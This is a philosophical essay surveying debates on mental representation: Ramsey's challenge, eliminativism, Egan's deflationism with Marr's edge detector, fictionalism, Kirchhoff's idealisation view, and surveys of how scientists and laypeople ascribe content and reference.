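In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey asks scientists who posit an internal representation to explain how it *functions as* one. Otherwise, calling it a representation adds nothing to a description of its causes and effects. For example, pulling a gun's trigger moves the firing pin, which sets off the cartridge. The pin covaries with the trigger and has the function of doing so, but it is only a link in a causal chain, and nobody thinks it represents the trigger.

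Cells that fire when there is an edge in front of the eye, and so cause other cells to fire, may be just like the firing pin. Ramsey thinks many of the states scientists call representations are of this kind. As Wu notes, Ramsey separates states that really represent from states that merely have a role in processing, and he finds that most supposed representations in cognitive science do not really represent anything. He came to think that the network models he had discussed with Stich and Garon contain no inner representations.

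Maps are better examples of representations, because a walker planning a route uses the map in place of the city. Ramsey accepts that some computational theories posit internal models that work this way. Gładziejewski tries to meet Ramsey's challenge by setting out conditions for structural representation.

The challenge can't show that there is no content anywhere, since each proposed representation has to be judged separately. But it makes covariance theories harder to defend, even when they include functions, because the firing pin has everything they require. Millikan could reply that the pin's movement doesn't guide anything that has to adapt to changing circumstances, as a bee's flight has to adapt to where the nectar is. The challenge also makes Facchin's doubts about generative models more important, because if nothing in the brain has the structure of a map, the best candidates for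 passing Ramsey's test are ruled out.

### Can an eliminativist believe in eliminativism?

Many people's first reaction to eliminativism is that nobody could consistently hold it. C. D. Broad made an objection of this kind as early as 1925, when he argued that if our judgements about the mind are mistaken, there must at least be mistaken judgements. The usual version is:

1. Anyone who sincerely asserts something believes it.
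2. Eliminativists sincerely assert that there are no beliefs.
3. So eliminativists have at least one belief.
4. So there are beliefs, and eliminativism is false.

The sentence "There are no beliefs" isn't a contradiction, and it was presumably true before there was life on Earth. The problem is supposed to arise when someone asserts it. Eliminativists reply that premise 1 is part of the folk psychology they reject. They say that whatever happens in people when they make assertions, it doesn't involve beliefs.

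Churchland illustrates the reply with a parallel he owes to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought that living things differ from dead ones because they contain a vital spirit. A vitalist could have answered someone who denied that vital spirit exists by saying that a person without it is dead, and that a dead person's words are meaningless noise, so the denial refutes itself. This answer fails because it assumes that life requires vital spirit. In the same way, the argument above assumes that assertion requires belief.

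Boghossian has a stronger version. He argues that eliminativists' reasons for denying that thoughts have content apply equally to sentences. But they also want to say that sentences such as "Anna's thought is about Paris" are false, and a sentence can be false only if there is some way things would have to be for it to be true, which is a kind of content. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey reply that this assumes that meaning consists in truth conditions, and an eliminativist could look for a different theory of meaning. They admit that such a theory would be hard to find, which in their view makes eliminativism implausible but not incoherent.

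So the charge of self-refutation fails as a proof, but it leaves eliminativists with something to explain. Churchland needs an account of assertion without belief, though he can still say that brains represent the world in some other format. Rosenberg has a much harder task, because he has to explain what is wrong with folk psychology without calling it false, and how Kandel's results can be evidence for anything if no thought or sentence is about sea slugs. The parallel with vital spirit helps him less, because biologists eventually explained life in terms of chemistry, while nobody has explained what makes one theory better than another if neither is about anything. Hutto and Myin avoid the problem because they accept that language has content, and they state their thesis in language.

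## Deflationism and fictionalism: content as a useful description

People are good at explaining each other's behavior by describing each other's thoughts, which is puzzling if no thought is about anything. Frances Egan keeps these explanations but gives a different account of why they work. When neuroscientists find cells that fire in response to edges, they usually say the cells represent edges. Egan accepts that the cells exist and that their firing has effects, but she thinks "represents an edge" is a *gloss*, an informal description that scientists add because it is useful to them.

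Egan (2025), in *Deflating Mental Representation*, a book that is free to read online, applies this idea to neuroscience, to everyday talk about beliefs and to perception. Her own summary, the *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, gives three claims:

- We can treat a state as a representation without supposing that a special relation connects it to what it is about.
- Content isn't essential to a state. The very same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
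- People always ascribe content for some purpose, and they use it to describe features of the mind that aren't themselves intentional.

Her argument starts from the failure of covariance, function and resemblance to settle on one content for each state. Philosophers could keep adding conditions until they got the right answers. But Egan thinks, much as Cummins did about Fodor's theory, that a very complicated condition wouldn't explain why a thought is about horses. Meanwhile, scientists have gone on ascribing content without waiting for philosophers to finish. In *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, Johan Heemskerk reconstructs her argument roughly like this:

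1. Content explains a mental capacity only if it is part of the scientific theory of that capacity.
2. It is part of the theory only if scientists classify brain states partly by their contents, and a natural relation determines those contents.
3. Scientists classify the states by the mathematical functions they compute.
4. Scientists' purposes help to determine which contents they ascribe.
5. So content isn't part of the theory and doesn't explain the capacity.

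### From physical states to "represents an edge"

In Egan's adding device, two physical states cause a third. One mapping identifies these states as vehicles, ignoring differences that don't affect the result, such as tiny variations in voltage. A second mapping assigns numbers to the vehicles, for example 53, 47 and 100. The device computes addition if, over a wide enough range of inputs, the states assigned to two numbers cause the state assigned to their sum.

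We can then say that the states represent those numbers, which Egan calls their *mathematical content*. She thinks this follows trivially from describing the device as adding, and sees little point in asking whether a circuit *really* represents 53. The device would work the same way whether a shopkeeper used it to add prices or a librarian used it to count books. When we say that its states represent euros or books, we give them what Egan calls *cognitive content*, which is about things in the world.

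Her main scientific example is David Marr's 1982 theory of how the visual system finds edges. According to Marr, it computes a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian:

output = ∇²(*G* ∗ *I*)

*I* is the light intensity at each point in the image. *G* ∗ *I* is a smoothed image, in which the value at each point is a weighted average of the intensities at and around that point. The weights follow a bell-shaped curve. The Laplacian, ∇², measures how fast the slope of the intensity is changing.

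We can see how this works with a single row of eight points. We smooth the row by adding half of each point's intensity to a quarter of each neighbour's. We then get the output at a point by adding the smoothed values on either side of it and subtracting twice the point's own smoothed value.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
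| Smoothed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The output switches from positive to negative between positions 4 and 5, exactly where the intensity jumps. Smoothing reduces the effect of noise. For example, it would shrink a stray 18 in a row of tens to 14.

This calculation is not defined in terms of edges. The same steps applied to a series of sound levels would find when a noise starts. The calculation helps people see because, in our surroundings, a sharp change in light usually comes from the edge of an object. Egan calls facts like this the *ecological component* of a theory.

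| Layer | Adding device | Marr's edge detector |
|---|---|---|
| Physical states | States of circuits | Firing of groups of cells |
| Function computed | Addition | Laplacian of a Gaussian |
| Mathematical content | 53, 47 and 100 | Light intensities and their rates of change |
| Normal environment | The numbers people enter match the prices of goods | Sharp changes in light usually come from edges |
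| Gloss | "The bill is 100 euros" | "This represents an edge" |

Egan's *theory proper* includes everything above the last row and the steps of the calculation. She thinks it is enough to explain how people manage to see where objects are. When she says that content isn't essential, she means that the same cells could perform the same calculation if sharp changes in light usually came from shadows instead. Scientists would then probably say that the cells represented shadows.

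The gloss still has several uses. Scientists began by asking how people see what is in front of them, and the gloss connects the calculation with that question. It also picks out one part of a long causal chain. Scientists usually mention the edge rather than the pattern on the retina because they want to explain how people deal with objects. A gloss can also stand in for an unfinished theory. Marr called one of his structures EDGE, which indicated the role it would play in the rest of the theory.

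Scientists also use the gloss to sort a mechanism's responses into successes and mistakes. Suppose a sharp shadow on a smooth wall makes some of Anna's cells fire. The cells misrepresent the wall if they represent an edge, but not if they represent a sharp change in light. For Egan, the right description depends partly on what we want to explain, as with the frog and the pellet.

### Temperatures and beliefs

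Egan compares ascribing content with measuring. If Anna's room is at 20 °C, it has a temperature that we can pick out with the number 20, but there is no number in the room. Some features of the numbers correspond to features of temperature and others don't. The difference in temperature between 10 and 20 degrees is the same as between 20 and 30, just as it is for the numbers. But a room at 40 °C isn't twice as hot as one at 20 °C, as we can see by converting to Fahrenheit, which gives 104 and 68 degrees. We have to investigate temperature itself to find out which features of the numbers correspond to it.

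She thinks the same is true of "Anna believes that it is raining". The words "it is raining" have a grammatical structure, but it doesn't follow that Anna's belief has one, or that, as Fodor thought, she has a sentence in her head. The report picks out whatever complex of causes in Anna makes her take an umbrella and say that it's wet outside, but it doesn't specify how her brain is organised. If this is right, people could have beliefs even if there were no language of thought, although each report would still need some complex of causes to pick out.

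Orlandi finds the comparison helpful but doubts that it goes far enough. We can choose freely between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but it isn't clear what choosing a different scale would mean for beliefs.

Egan's book suggests an answer based on Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. Twin Earth is just like our planet, except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical that looks and behaves like water, which philosophers call *twater*. Oscar, who lives on Earth, has thoughts about water, while his physical duplicate on Twin Earth has thoughts about twater. Egan says the two contents pick out the same complex of causes in both men, just as 212 °F and 100 °C pick out the same temperature.

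The 2025 *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* objects that 212 °F and 100 °C are the same property, whereas water and twater are different substances. This misreads the comparison, in which the two liquids correspond to the two numbers, which also differ, and the shared temperature corresponds to the state that the twins share. The review has a better point when it cites Burge, who thinks people's surroundings help determine their mental states. If he is right, the twins aren't in the same state, and Egan's comparison simply assumes that they are.

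The comparison with temperature scales is more convincing here than in Dennett's case of Ella, where Brown and Jones made different predictions. We can predict that a thirsty twin will go to the tap whether we describe the twins' thoughts as being about water or twater. But nobody has a general rule for converting one way of describing beliefs into another, like the exact rule for converting Fahrenheit to Celsius.

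### Why does the gloss work?

In Orlandi's example, ascribing a belief about rain to Anna correctly picks out the state that makes her take an umbrella, not one that makes her laugh uncontrollably. A realist can say this works because Anna really does represent the rain. Orlandi thinks Egan needs to give a different explanation.

Egan can explain why describing cells in the visual system as representing edges is useful. The cells respond to edges in normal conditions, and their firing affects what people do next. "Represents an edge" is a short way of pointing to these facts. This explanation is harder to extend to beliefs. When Anna thinks about Napoleon, nothing in her surroundings varies with her thought in the way that edges vary with the firing of the cells. Egan's 2020 paper leaves for later the question of how her account of neuroscience relates to the contents of a person's thoughts,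 and her book's comparison with temperature is better at explaining what a belief report does than why the report succeeds.

Orlandi also denies that indeterminacy implies deflationism, citing a similar argument in Ramsey's *Defending Representation Realism* (2021). If we can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on our interests. Orlandi doubts that a state in the auditory system is the same kind of state as one in the visual system just because both compute the same function. Similarly, a barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where.

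Egan agrees that facts about a mechanism limit what we can say it represents. For example, we couldn't interpret brain states as representing share prices unless they tracked the market. Egan and Orlandi disagree about what to say when the facts allow several contents. Orlandi can answer that the state has all of them, whatever anyone wants to explain, as Bergman's view allows for the frog. Egan's argument doesn't rule this out, so indeterminacy alone doesn't establish her view.

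Orlandi doesn't think the barometer example settles the matter either. The barometer is an altimeter because a pilot uses it as one, but brain states have no users, and the biological functions that might take the place of users are indeterminate too.

### Are vehicles any more objective than content?

Even if content depends on our purposes, Egan needs the vehicles to exist independently of them. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that neuroscientists can't identify vehicles without ascribing content. Researchers look for neural activity that correlates with something in an experiment, such as a cue or a feature of a picture. They hypothesize that the activity represents that thing, then test and revise the hypothesis. They may decide that the timing of a cell's firing matters rather than its rate, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells rather than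 a single one. Mace and Roskies think that if content plays such a large part in identifying the vehicles, leaving it out of the theory is only a verbal manoeuvre.

Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that what researchers vary in an experiment isn't yet content. The correlation between a cue and some neural activity is a causal fact that belongs to the theory, and her dispute with realists is over whether such facts are enough to determine a content. She accepts that provisionally ascribing content can help researchers find a vehicle, but denies that this makes content an essential property of the vehicle. She adds that scientists want a theory that would still apply in surroundings where the gloss that helped them develop it made no sense.

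This answers the argument from discovery, since the idea that leads someone to a result needn't be part of the result. It doesn't fully answer the worry about *vehicle indeterminacy*. Suppose the evidence fits a description in terms of single cells as well as one in terms of populations, and researchers choose between them based on what they want to explain. The vehicles would then depend on the researchers' purposes as much as the contents do. Mace and Roskies suspect that the view will collapse into either pragmatism or realism about both vehicles and contents. Egan can avoid this if the causal facts favour one division into vehicles, but whether they do is partly an empirical question.

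A similar problem arises for the function that a mechanism computes. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, describes an electronic gate whose output voltage is high if either input is high, and otherwise low:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low |
| Low | High | High |
| High | Low | High |
| High | High | High |

If "high" means true, the output is true when at least one input is true, so the gate computes OR. If "low" means true, the output is true only when both inputs are, so the same gate computes AND.

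Shagrir connects the gate to two touch sensors and an arm. In one arrangement, touching either sensor makes the arm move, and we would explain this by saying the gate computes OR. In another, the arm moves only if both are touched, and we would say it computes AND. Shagrir suggests that what the voltages represent determines which description is right. If so, the function the gate computes depends on content, and if content is a gloss, the function is partly a gloss too.

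In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan points out that the arrangements differ in which voltages the gate receives and what happens as a result. We can state these causal facts without saying that anything represents anything. She is right about the wiring, but the same wiring can be described in more than one way. In the first arrangement, we could also say that the arm stays still if and only if the first sensor *and* the second are untouched, which describes the same behaviour using AND. If both descriptions specify the same causal organisation, the choice between them is harmless, but then which mathematical content we assign is no more objective than whether we use Celsius or Fahrenheit.

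### Is this eliminativism in disguise?

Egan says that if science succeeds in explaining our mental capacities, notions such as content will eventually drop out of the explanation. Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, accepts this about science but denies that it counts against content. She uses Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between the "space of causes", where we explain events by what brought them about, and the "space of reasons", where we ask whether beliefs are justified. If scientific explanations include only causes by design, the absence of content from them doesn't show that there is none, just as a chemist's analysis of a banknote doesn't show that it is worthless because it leaves out the note's value.

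In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan denies that she has to choose between the scientific and everyday pictures of people, and says that everyday psychology belongs to both. When Karl says that Anna took an umbrella because she thought it was raining, he gives a cause of her action and shows that it was reasonable. People also train one another to meet standards of rationality, which makes them easier to predict. This describes the practice well, but Chirimuuta can accept it and still ask why the everyday claim about Anna's belief needs support from neuroscience to be true.

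Hutto and Myin criticise deflationism from the opposite direction. They had offered three responses to their hard problem of content: give content up, hope that someone will naturalise it, or accept it as a basic feature of the world. Egan proposes a fourth, which is to keep content but confine it to the gloss. Hutto and Myin reply in *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* that if talk of representation is only convenient labelling, the main reason for positing representations has gone. Deflationists' arguments, if sound, support the view that some minds work without content.

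Egan would probably answer that scientists posit vehicles because they need causes, and those causes exist whether or not anyone labels them. She distinguishes a vehicle from other links in a causal chain by the content scientists assign to it. Ramsey would say that this explains representation away. Egan replies that a successful explanation often seems to leave out what it explains, as when biochemists explained life without mentioning a vital force.

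Egan therefore differs little from Hutto and Myin about what frogs have in their heads. Both sides accept structures that guide behaviour and deny that these have determinate contents independently of us. But Egan explains why it is useful for scientists to talk about content. She also thinks they would still need a gloss if someone did naturalise content. For example, a plant's internal clock might meet the conditions for representing the time of day, and we would then have to connect this thin kind of representation with the thoughts and feelings we know in our own case.

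### Fictionalism

A reader can say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street without believing that he exists. Fictionalists treat talk of mental representation in a similar way. Mark Sprevak's *Fictionalism about Neural Representations* (2013) explores this idea for neuroscience. Fictionalism would let scientists keep a useful way of talking while sparing philosophers the job of naturalising content. But Sprevak raises two serious objections. The first is that philosophers would still have to do that job. This seems right, because we would still have to say which facts about a cell make "It represents an edge" the correct thing to say within the fiction. The second is that fictional representations can't provide the explanations that scientists need.

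Egan's view handles the second point better, because her vehicles are real and can cause things, which fictional objects can't. Downey (2018) defends the fictionalist reading of predictive processing, on which our explanations need representations even though representations aren't real. But Sprevak's challenge remains, since scientists normally treat an explanation's success as evidence that the things it mentions exist.

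In *Fictionalism and intentionality*, Toon applies fictionalism to everyday talk about thoughts. Someone who says that George's money troubles are a heavy burden pretends that he is carrying a weight in order to say something true about his finances and sleepless nights. According to Toon, "Tom believes the train leaves at 12.03" works the same way. We pretend that Tom has a notebook in his head to make a claim about his behaviour. The claim is true if he hurries to the platform at 12.02 and says "12.03" when asked.

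A common objection is that pretending requires imagination, which is itself a mental state with content. Toon replies that pretence is a public activity with rules, so an actor can be pretending to be a police inspector even while he is thinking about collecting the children from school. Toon accepts that plays and sentences have content, and thinks they get it from social norms. In the pretence about Tom, we talk as if this kind of content were in his head. Hutto and Myin hold a similar view of public content, and like them, Toon needs to explain how norms produce meaning.

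Toon goes further and argues that the ordinary idea of an inner representation doesn't make sense. We understand representation from words and maps, which depend on social conventions, and there are no such conventions inside the head. This argument doesn't rule out every kind of inner representation, because Millikan and others use a technical notion that doesn't depend on convention. Toon allows that one of their accounts might succeed.

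On Toon's view, behaviour also determines whether someone has a belief. Tom has his belief because of how he behaves, even if nobody is there to describe him. Block's machine, which looks up its answers in a list, would then have beliefs too, provided the list covered everything a person would do. Egan avoids this result more easily, because for her a belief report picks out a cause of behaviour, and the causes of the machine's behaviour are quite unlike the causes of Tom's.

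### Idealised brains

The ideal gas law, *pV* = *nRT*, relates a gas's pressure, volume, quantity and temperature. Its derivation assumes that molecules have no size and don't attract each other. No gas meets these assumptions, but the law still describes many real gases well. Kirchhoff (2025), in *The Idealized Mind*, claims that neural representation is the same kind of idealisation, and that it is a mistake to be a realist, a fictionalist or an eliminativist about it. He writes in his introduction to the book for the Brains Blog that neurons don't literally send messages and that the brain doesn't literally compute. But he thinks, as he argued with Kiverstein and Robertson, that models describing them this way can be approximately true.

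He therefore rejects part of Egan's theory proper as well as the gloss. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Kirchhoff points out that the Laplacian of a Gaussian assumes a perfectly smooth, noise-free image and an infinitely precise calculation over an infinite area. Neurons can't do this, so he concludes that they do not literally compute the function.

In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, Egan accepts the idealisation but rejects the conclusion, because every physical system is noisy and the same reasoning would imply that no laptop computes either. Maley makes a similar objection in *Comments on The Idealized Mind*. Kirchhoff replies that his claim is about brains and doesn't depend on what we say about laptops. He also says that being *interpretable* as adding isn't the same as adding. Egan asks what more there could be to adding than having the right causal organisation.

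Her argument is the stronger one. The calculation with eight numbers needs no infinite area, and cells that performed roughly that calculation would be approximating Marr's function. The vehicles are groups of neurons, which exist however much the mathematics idealises them.

The comparison with gases has another weakness. We know real molecules have some size and attract each other a little, so we can say what the ideal gas law leaves out and when it will fail, but it is less clear what real property neural representation idealises. Wolfgang Stegemann raises this problem in a comment on Kirchhoff's introduction, noting that "represents" could refer to a correlation, a meaning or a role in a system. Kirchhoff's view of content comes close to Egan's if the real property is a correlation, but if it is a less tidy kind of content, Kirchhoff has to accept that the brain contains content of that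 kind.

### When is an ascription mistaken?

Suppose a researcher says that certain cells represent edges. In one case, the cells respond to edges in normal conditions. In another, later tests show that they respond only to flickering light.

| View | The cells respond to edges | The cells respond only to flicker |
|---|---|---|
| Egan | Correct for some explanatory purposes | Mistaken |
| Fictionalism about neural representation | Literally false, but correct within the fiction | Incorrect within the fiction too |
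| Kirchhoff | Not literally true, but possibly part of a good model | Part of a poor model |

Kirchhoff's position is the hardest to pin down. In the book, he calls computation false of nervous systems if taken literally, but Zoe Drayson, in a comment on The Brains Blog, reads him as holding that some scientific theories are neither true nor false. An example in *Response to Karl Friston*, Kirchhoff's reply to another critic, suggests how he could still allow for mistakes. Galileo's law says that a ball rolling down one side of a bowl will rise to the same height on the other. Friction and air resistance stop real balls from doing so, but the law holds in the idealised model, and someone who said the model's ball would rise only halfway would be wrong. A researcher could likewise misapply a model of the visual system, or apply it correctly and find that it is no guide to real cells.

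Toon holds that an ascription of belief is mistaken when the person's behaviour doesn't fit it. "Tom believes the train leaves at 12.03" is false if he strolls to the waiting room at 12.02 and tells people that it leaves at 12.13.

Realists recognise a further kind of mistake. Suppose one researcher says that the cells represent edges and another says that they represent sharp changes in light. Each description suits what its author wants to explain, and the cells respond to both. Millikan could say that one researcher is wrong, because the cells' past responses helped people only when there was an edge, whereas Egan can say only that one description is less useful for a given purpose.

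## How scientists and ordinary speakers ascribe content

Egan's claim that neuroscientists use content only as a gloss is partly about how scientists work, so we can test it by asking them. It is less clear how the way anyone talks could show whether content is real.

### Six ways to describe a brain response

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) asked researchers to describe the results of invented brain studies. They registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised on blogs and mailing lists. The survey was completed by 736 people, and after exclusions they analysed answers from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

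Participants read about experiments in which people looked at pictures of faces and of other things, such as houses. Equipment recorded activity in the fusiform face area, a part of the brain known for responding to faces. Participants then rated six statements about this activity from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree):

- Three were intentional: the activity *represents* the stimulus, is *about* it, or *identifies* it.
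- Two were causal: it *responds to* the stimulus, or *processes* it.
- One was about information: it *carries information* about the stimulus.

Everyone took part in four studies, in random order. In three of them, different participants read different versions of the story.

| Study | What the story varied | Effect on calling the response a representation |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A single neuron or a whole brain area | Very little |
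| Specificity | The area responds only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; no clear effect for neuroscientists |
| Function | The area's activity only correlates with faces, or also contributes to a wider network | None found |
| Error | Nothing: the face area responds once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that this was a misrepresentation |

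A very large majority in all three disciplines answered yes to "Does cognition involve representations?" Yet on average, neuroscientists and psychologists neither agreed nor disagreed that the response represented its stimulus. They were much more willing to say that it responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it. Their answers about representation clustered around the middle of the scale rather than splitting into two opposed camps.

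The scientists did not treat all six descriptions alike and were not willing to say that the brain had misrepresented something, contrary to what Favela and Machery had predicted. They concluded that the scientists' concept of representation may be too imprecise to distinguish representations from natural signs, such as smoke or tree rings, which can't be false.

The study of error is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The choice of description accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the ratings in the other three studies, but only 2% in this one. Participants may therefore have been reluctant to say that the brain had done anything wrong, whatever the wording. Someone with a clear concept of representation could also deny that there was a mistake. On Neander's theory, for example, a healthy toad that turns towards cardboard isn't in error. A neuroscientist might also think that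 the face area represents a certain arrangement of shapes, which some houses share.

### What the survey could not separate

Nearly nine in ten of the neuroscientists and psychologists were in the United States, and the sample was too small to compare subfields, which may use the word "representation" differently. In the podcast discussion *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), the philosopher Rosa Cao suggests that people from computer science use the word for anything that carries information about a stimulus. She thinks that in systems neuroscience it often just means the current pattern of neural activity.

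As Baker points out in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, the study of function was about what an area contributes to a larger system, not what evolution selected it for, so it didn't test teleosemantics. He suggests comparing a network found in one species with one that is evolutionarily old. In *Reply to Ben Baker*, Favela and Machery doubt that mentioning evolution would have changed the answers, but they agree that only an experiment could settle this.

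A rating of 4 is also hard to interpret. Participants might not have known what "represents" requires, or they might have known and thought that one recording was too little evidence. A reader of Favela and Machery's *Precis* of the paper suggested that scientists may want to know a lot about a brain area before saying that it got something wrong. The reply conceded that the data can't exclude this, but added that published papers readily say that the area represents faces, and asked why the participants were so hesitant. Andrew Richmond mentions one possible reason, which is that philosophers were asking, and scientists may know that philosophers are fussy about the word "represents".

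### What researchers say when asked for a definition

In an earlier and more direct survey, *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) wrote to 266 researchers whose papers used "representation" for something in the brain that stands for something in the world. About half studied *place cells*, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. The others used *multivariate pattern analysis*, in which a computer program learns to tell from a brain scan, for example, what someone is looking at. Vilarroya asked them to define representation intuitively, and to say whether and how it can be measured and whether to look for it in cells, groups of cells or networks. He received 102 sets of answers.

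Nearly every reply gave a different definition, but all except one author mentioned both something neural and something in the environment. Some said the neural activity "points to" or "designates" its object, and others that it carries information about it, encodes it, or maps it. Talk of information resembles a covariance theory and talk of maps resembles a structural one, though Vilarroya warns against reading a theory into a choice of verb. He thinks most of the authors could accept that a neural representation is a pattern of activity that, within the brain's internal workings, stands for some feature of the environment.

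Vilarroya's respondents, like Favela and Machery's participants, accepted representations at different scales. Nearly all thought that a representation could be in single cells or in large networks, depending on what it represented. But Vilarroya also finds stricter requirements in the replies and the literature. The neural activity should be able to function as a representation even when the thing it represents is absent. That thing should matter to the animal, because with enough data a researcher could find activity that correlates with almost anything, such as objects that weigh less than 125 grams. Researchers should also be able to identify what is represented independently of the activity, so that they can tell whether an animal has correctly represented a rabbit or has misrepresented a fox as one.

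This seems to conflict with the later finding about misrepresentation. But Vilarroya didn't count how many authors accepted that neural activity can misrepresent, and the requirement is partly his own reconstruction. His participants were also defining a word they had used in print, whereas Favela and Machery's were judging a case someone else had described. People can often define a word reasonably well and still hesitate to apply it.

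### Reform the concept, drop it or leave it alone?

Favela and Machery concluded in the earliest version of their paper, *The Untenable Status Quo* (2022), that scientists should either reform the concept of representation or stop using it. They are more tentative in the published version, but warn that an imprecise concept can lead to pointless disputes. For example, brain scans show that areas for movement and perception are sometimes active when people use concepts. Some researchers take this activity to be part of the conceptual representation, while others think it only accompanies the representation. Without a clearer idea of what a representation is, they may never settle the question.

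Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the paper, accepts that scientists can't sort brain activity neatly into representations and everything else, but he denies that a concept has to sort things to be useful. Researchers who study misinformation borrow models from the study of viruses, and engineers use fluid mechanics to study traffic. If we asked the engineers whether they agreed that "the traffic is a fluid", we would learn little from their answers about how the concept of a fluid helps them. *Experimental philosophy of science* (2026) proposes a better kind of experiment, which compares how researchers do when they work on the same problem with different concepts. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo has done something similar with laypeople. She described a simple system to some of them by its functions and to others by its mechanism, and the two groups then made different judgments about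 what had caused what.

This is a good objection to the step from imprecision to elimination, but it gives realism little support. Nobody thinks traffic is literally a fluid, so if "representation" works the same way, neuroscientists could use the concept successfully even if nothing in the brain had content.

In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa think the concept is imprecise because neuroscience is unfinished. Cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light, which is why we see flashes when we press on our eyes. Scientists say the cells represent light because only the response to light is part of vision, the capacity they want to explain. For most capacities, nobody yet knows which neural properties matter, so it would be premature to fix the meaning of "representation". On any naturalistic theory of content, some facts about the brain and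 its history settle what something is about. A reader who objects that more data about firing rates could never settle this must therefore hold that all such theories are false.

Egan thinks the scientists aren't confused. In the discussion with Middlebrooks, she says they have in mind a correlation or a causal relation. Machery replies that if they meant only this, they would have rated "represents" like "responds to", and they didn't. But a gloss needn't mean the same as the causal facts it summarises. If ascribing content depends on an explanatory purpose, people who read a short story with no particular purpose may well be unsure what to say. The ratings are therefore compatible with Egan's view, but also with plain uncertainty.

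In his commentary *Where did real representations go?*, the neuroscientist John Krakauer objects instead to tolerating imprecision about a concept as important as representation. He has no doubt that people have mental representations, because he sees patients with brain disease lose them. He tells Middlebrooks that researchers seldom say that anything in a simple stretch reflex represents the position of a limb, but they call the same kind of correlation a representation when they find it in the prefrontal cortex during a thinking task. Machery notes that analysing the text of published papers could test this. If Krakauer is right, researchers sometimes use the word because of the task rather than because of anything special about the neurons.

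Favela and Machery have since added a third option, accepting the imprecision. Biologists in different fields, for example, understand "gene" somewhat differently, and this may help them talk to each other. Favela would still rather get rid of "representation". An essay in The Transmitter suggests cataloguing the word's senses so that scientists can say which one they mean. Favela and Machery also agree with Baker that neuroscientists who ascribe content to brain states "should not be understood literally". This sounds like fictionalism, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the ratings don't show whether scientists mean such statements literally.

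### Whom does "Gödel" refer to?

The best-known experiments on ordinary speakers concern names. They build on a story that Kripke invented to argue against the description theory of reference. Suppose that all John believes about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose also that a man called Schmidt actually proved it, and that Gödel stole the manuscript and took the credit. The description theory implies that when John says "Gödel", he is talking about Schmidt, who fits what John believes. The causal-historical theory implies that he is talking about Gödel. Kripke thought that John was clearly talking about Gödel, and many philosophers agreed.

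In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style* (2004), Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stich gave stories like this, in English, to about 70 students at Rutgers University in New Jersey and the University of Hong Kong. Some psychologists had found that Westerners rely more than East Asians on causal relations when they categorise things, so the team expected more of the Western students to agree with Kripke. Each student read two versions, one with Chinese names.

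| Type of story | Kripke's answer, Western students | Kripke's answer, Chinese students |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else fits the description (Gödel) | 57% | 32% |
| Nobody fits the description (Jonah) | 62% | 66% |

The groups differed significantly only on the Gödel stories. The variation within each group is at least as striking, since the Western students rejected Kripke's supposedly obvious answer more than 40% of the time.

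Critics have questioned both the result and the method. Barry Lam (2010) tested Cantonese speakers in Cantonese and found that they mostly agreed with Kripke, but Machery and colleagues then translated their original story into Chinese and got much the same result as before. Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood (2011) noticed that participants could interpret the question in two ways, as about whom John takes himself to be talking about or as about whom he is talking about given what the reader knows. When they made the second meaning clearer, more Americans gave Kripke's answer. But their later study with Japanese colleagues still found a difference between American and Japanese participants. Jincai Li and colleagues (2018) found a difference between American and Chinese children as young as seven. A meta-analysis by Noah van Dongen and colleagues (2021) also supports a difference between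 the cultures on average.

Genoveva Martí (2009) objected that the experiment was about people's theories of names, when what matters is how they use them. Machery, Christopher Olivola and Molly De Blanc responded by asking people in India, France and Mongolia whether a sentence containing the name was true. The answers were similar to the ones people gave when asked whom the speaker was talking about. But judging someone else's sentence isn't the same as producing one. Michael Devitt and Nicolas Porot (2018) had participants write about such cases in their own words, and the participants' use of the names counted strongly against description theories.

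### From usage to content

If the variation is real, we could explain it in at least three ways. One group may be wrong about reference, as people can be wrong about their own grammar. Or names may work differently for different speakers, so that "Gödel" refers to the thief when one student says it and to Schmidt when another does. "Football" refers to different games in London and Chicago, but there is still a fact about which game a Londoner is talking about. The third explanation is that nothing settles whom John means, and it is the only one of the three that threatens content realism.

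To get from the survey results to that conclusion, we would need an argument like this:

1. Competent people disagree, or are unsure, about what a word or brain state is about.
2. If its content were independent of describers, competent people would agree about it.
3. So its content isn't independent of describers.

Premise 2 is false in general. Chemists once disagreed about what happens when wood burns, but burning wood combined with oxygen regardless. Agreement wouldn't prove realism either, so the large majority who said that cognition involves representations haven't shown that it does. If Millikan is right about frogs, what a frog's state represents doesn't depend on what people say in a survey.

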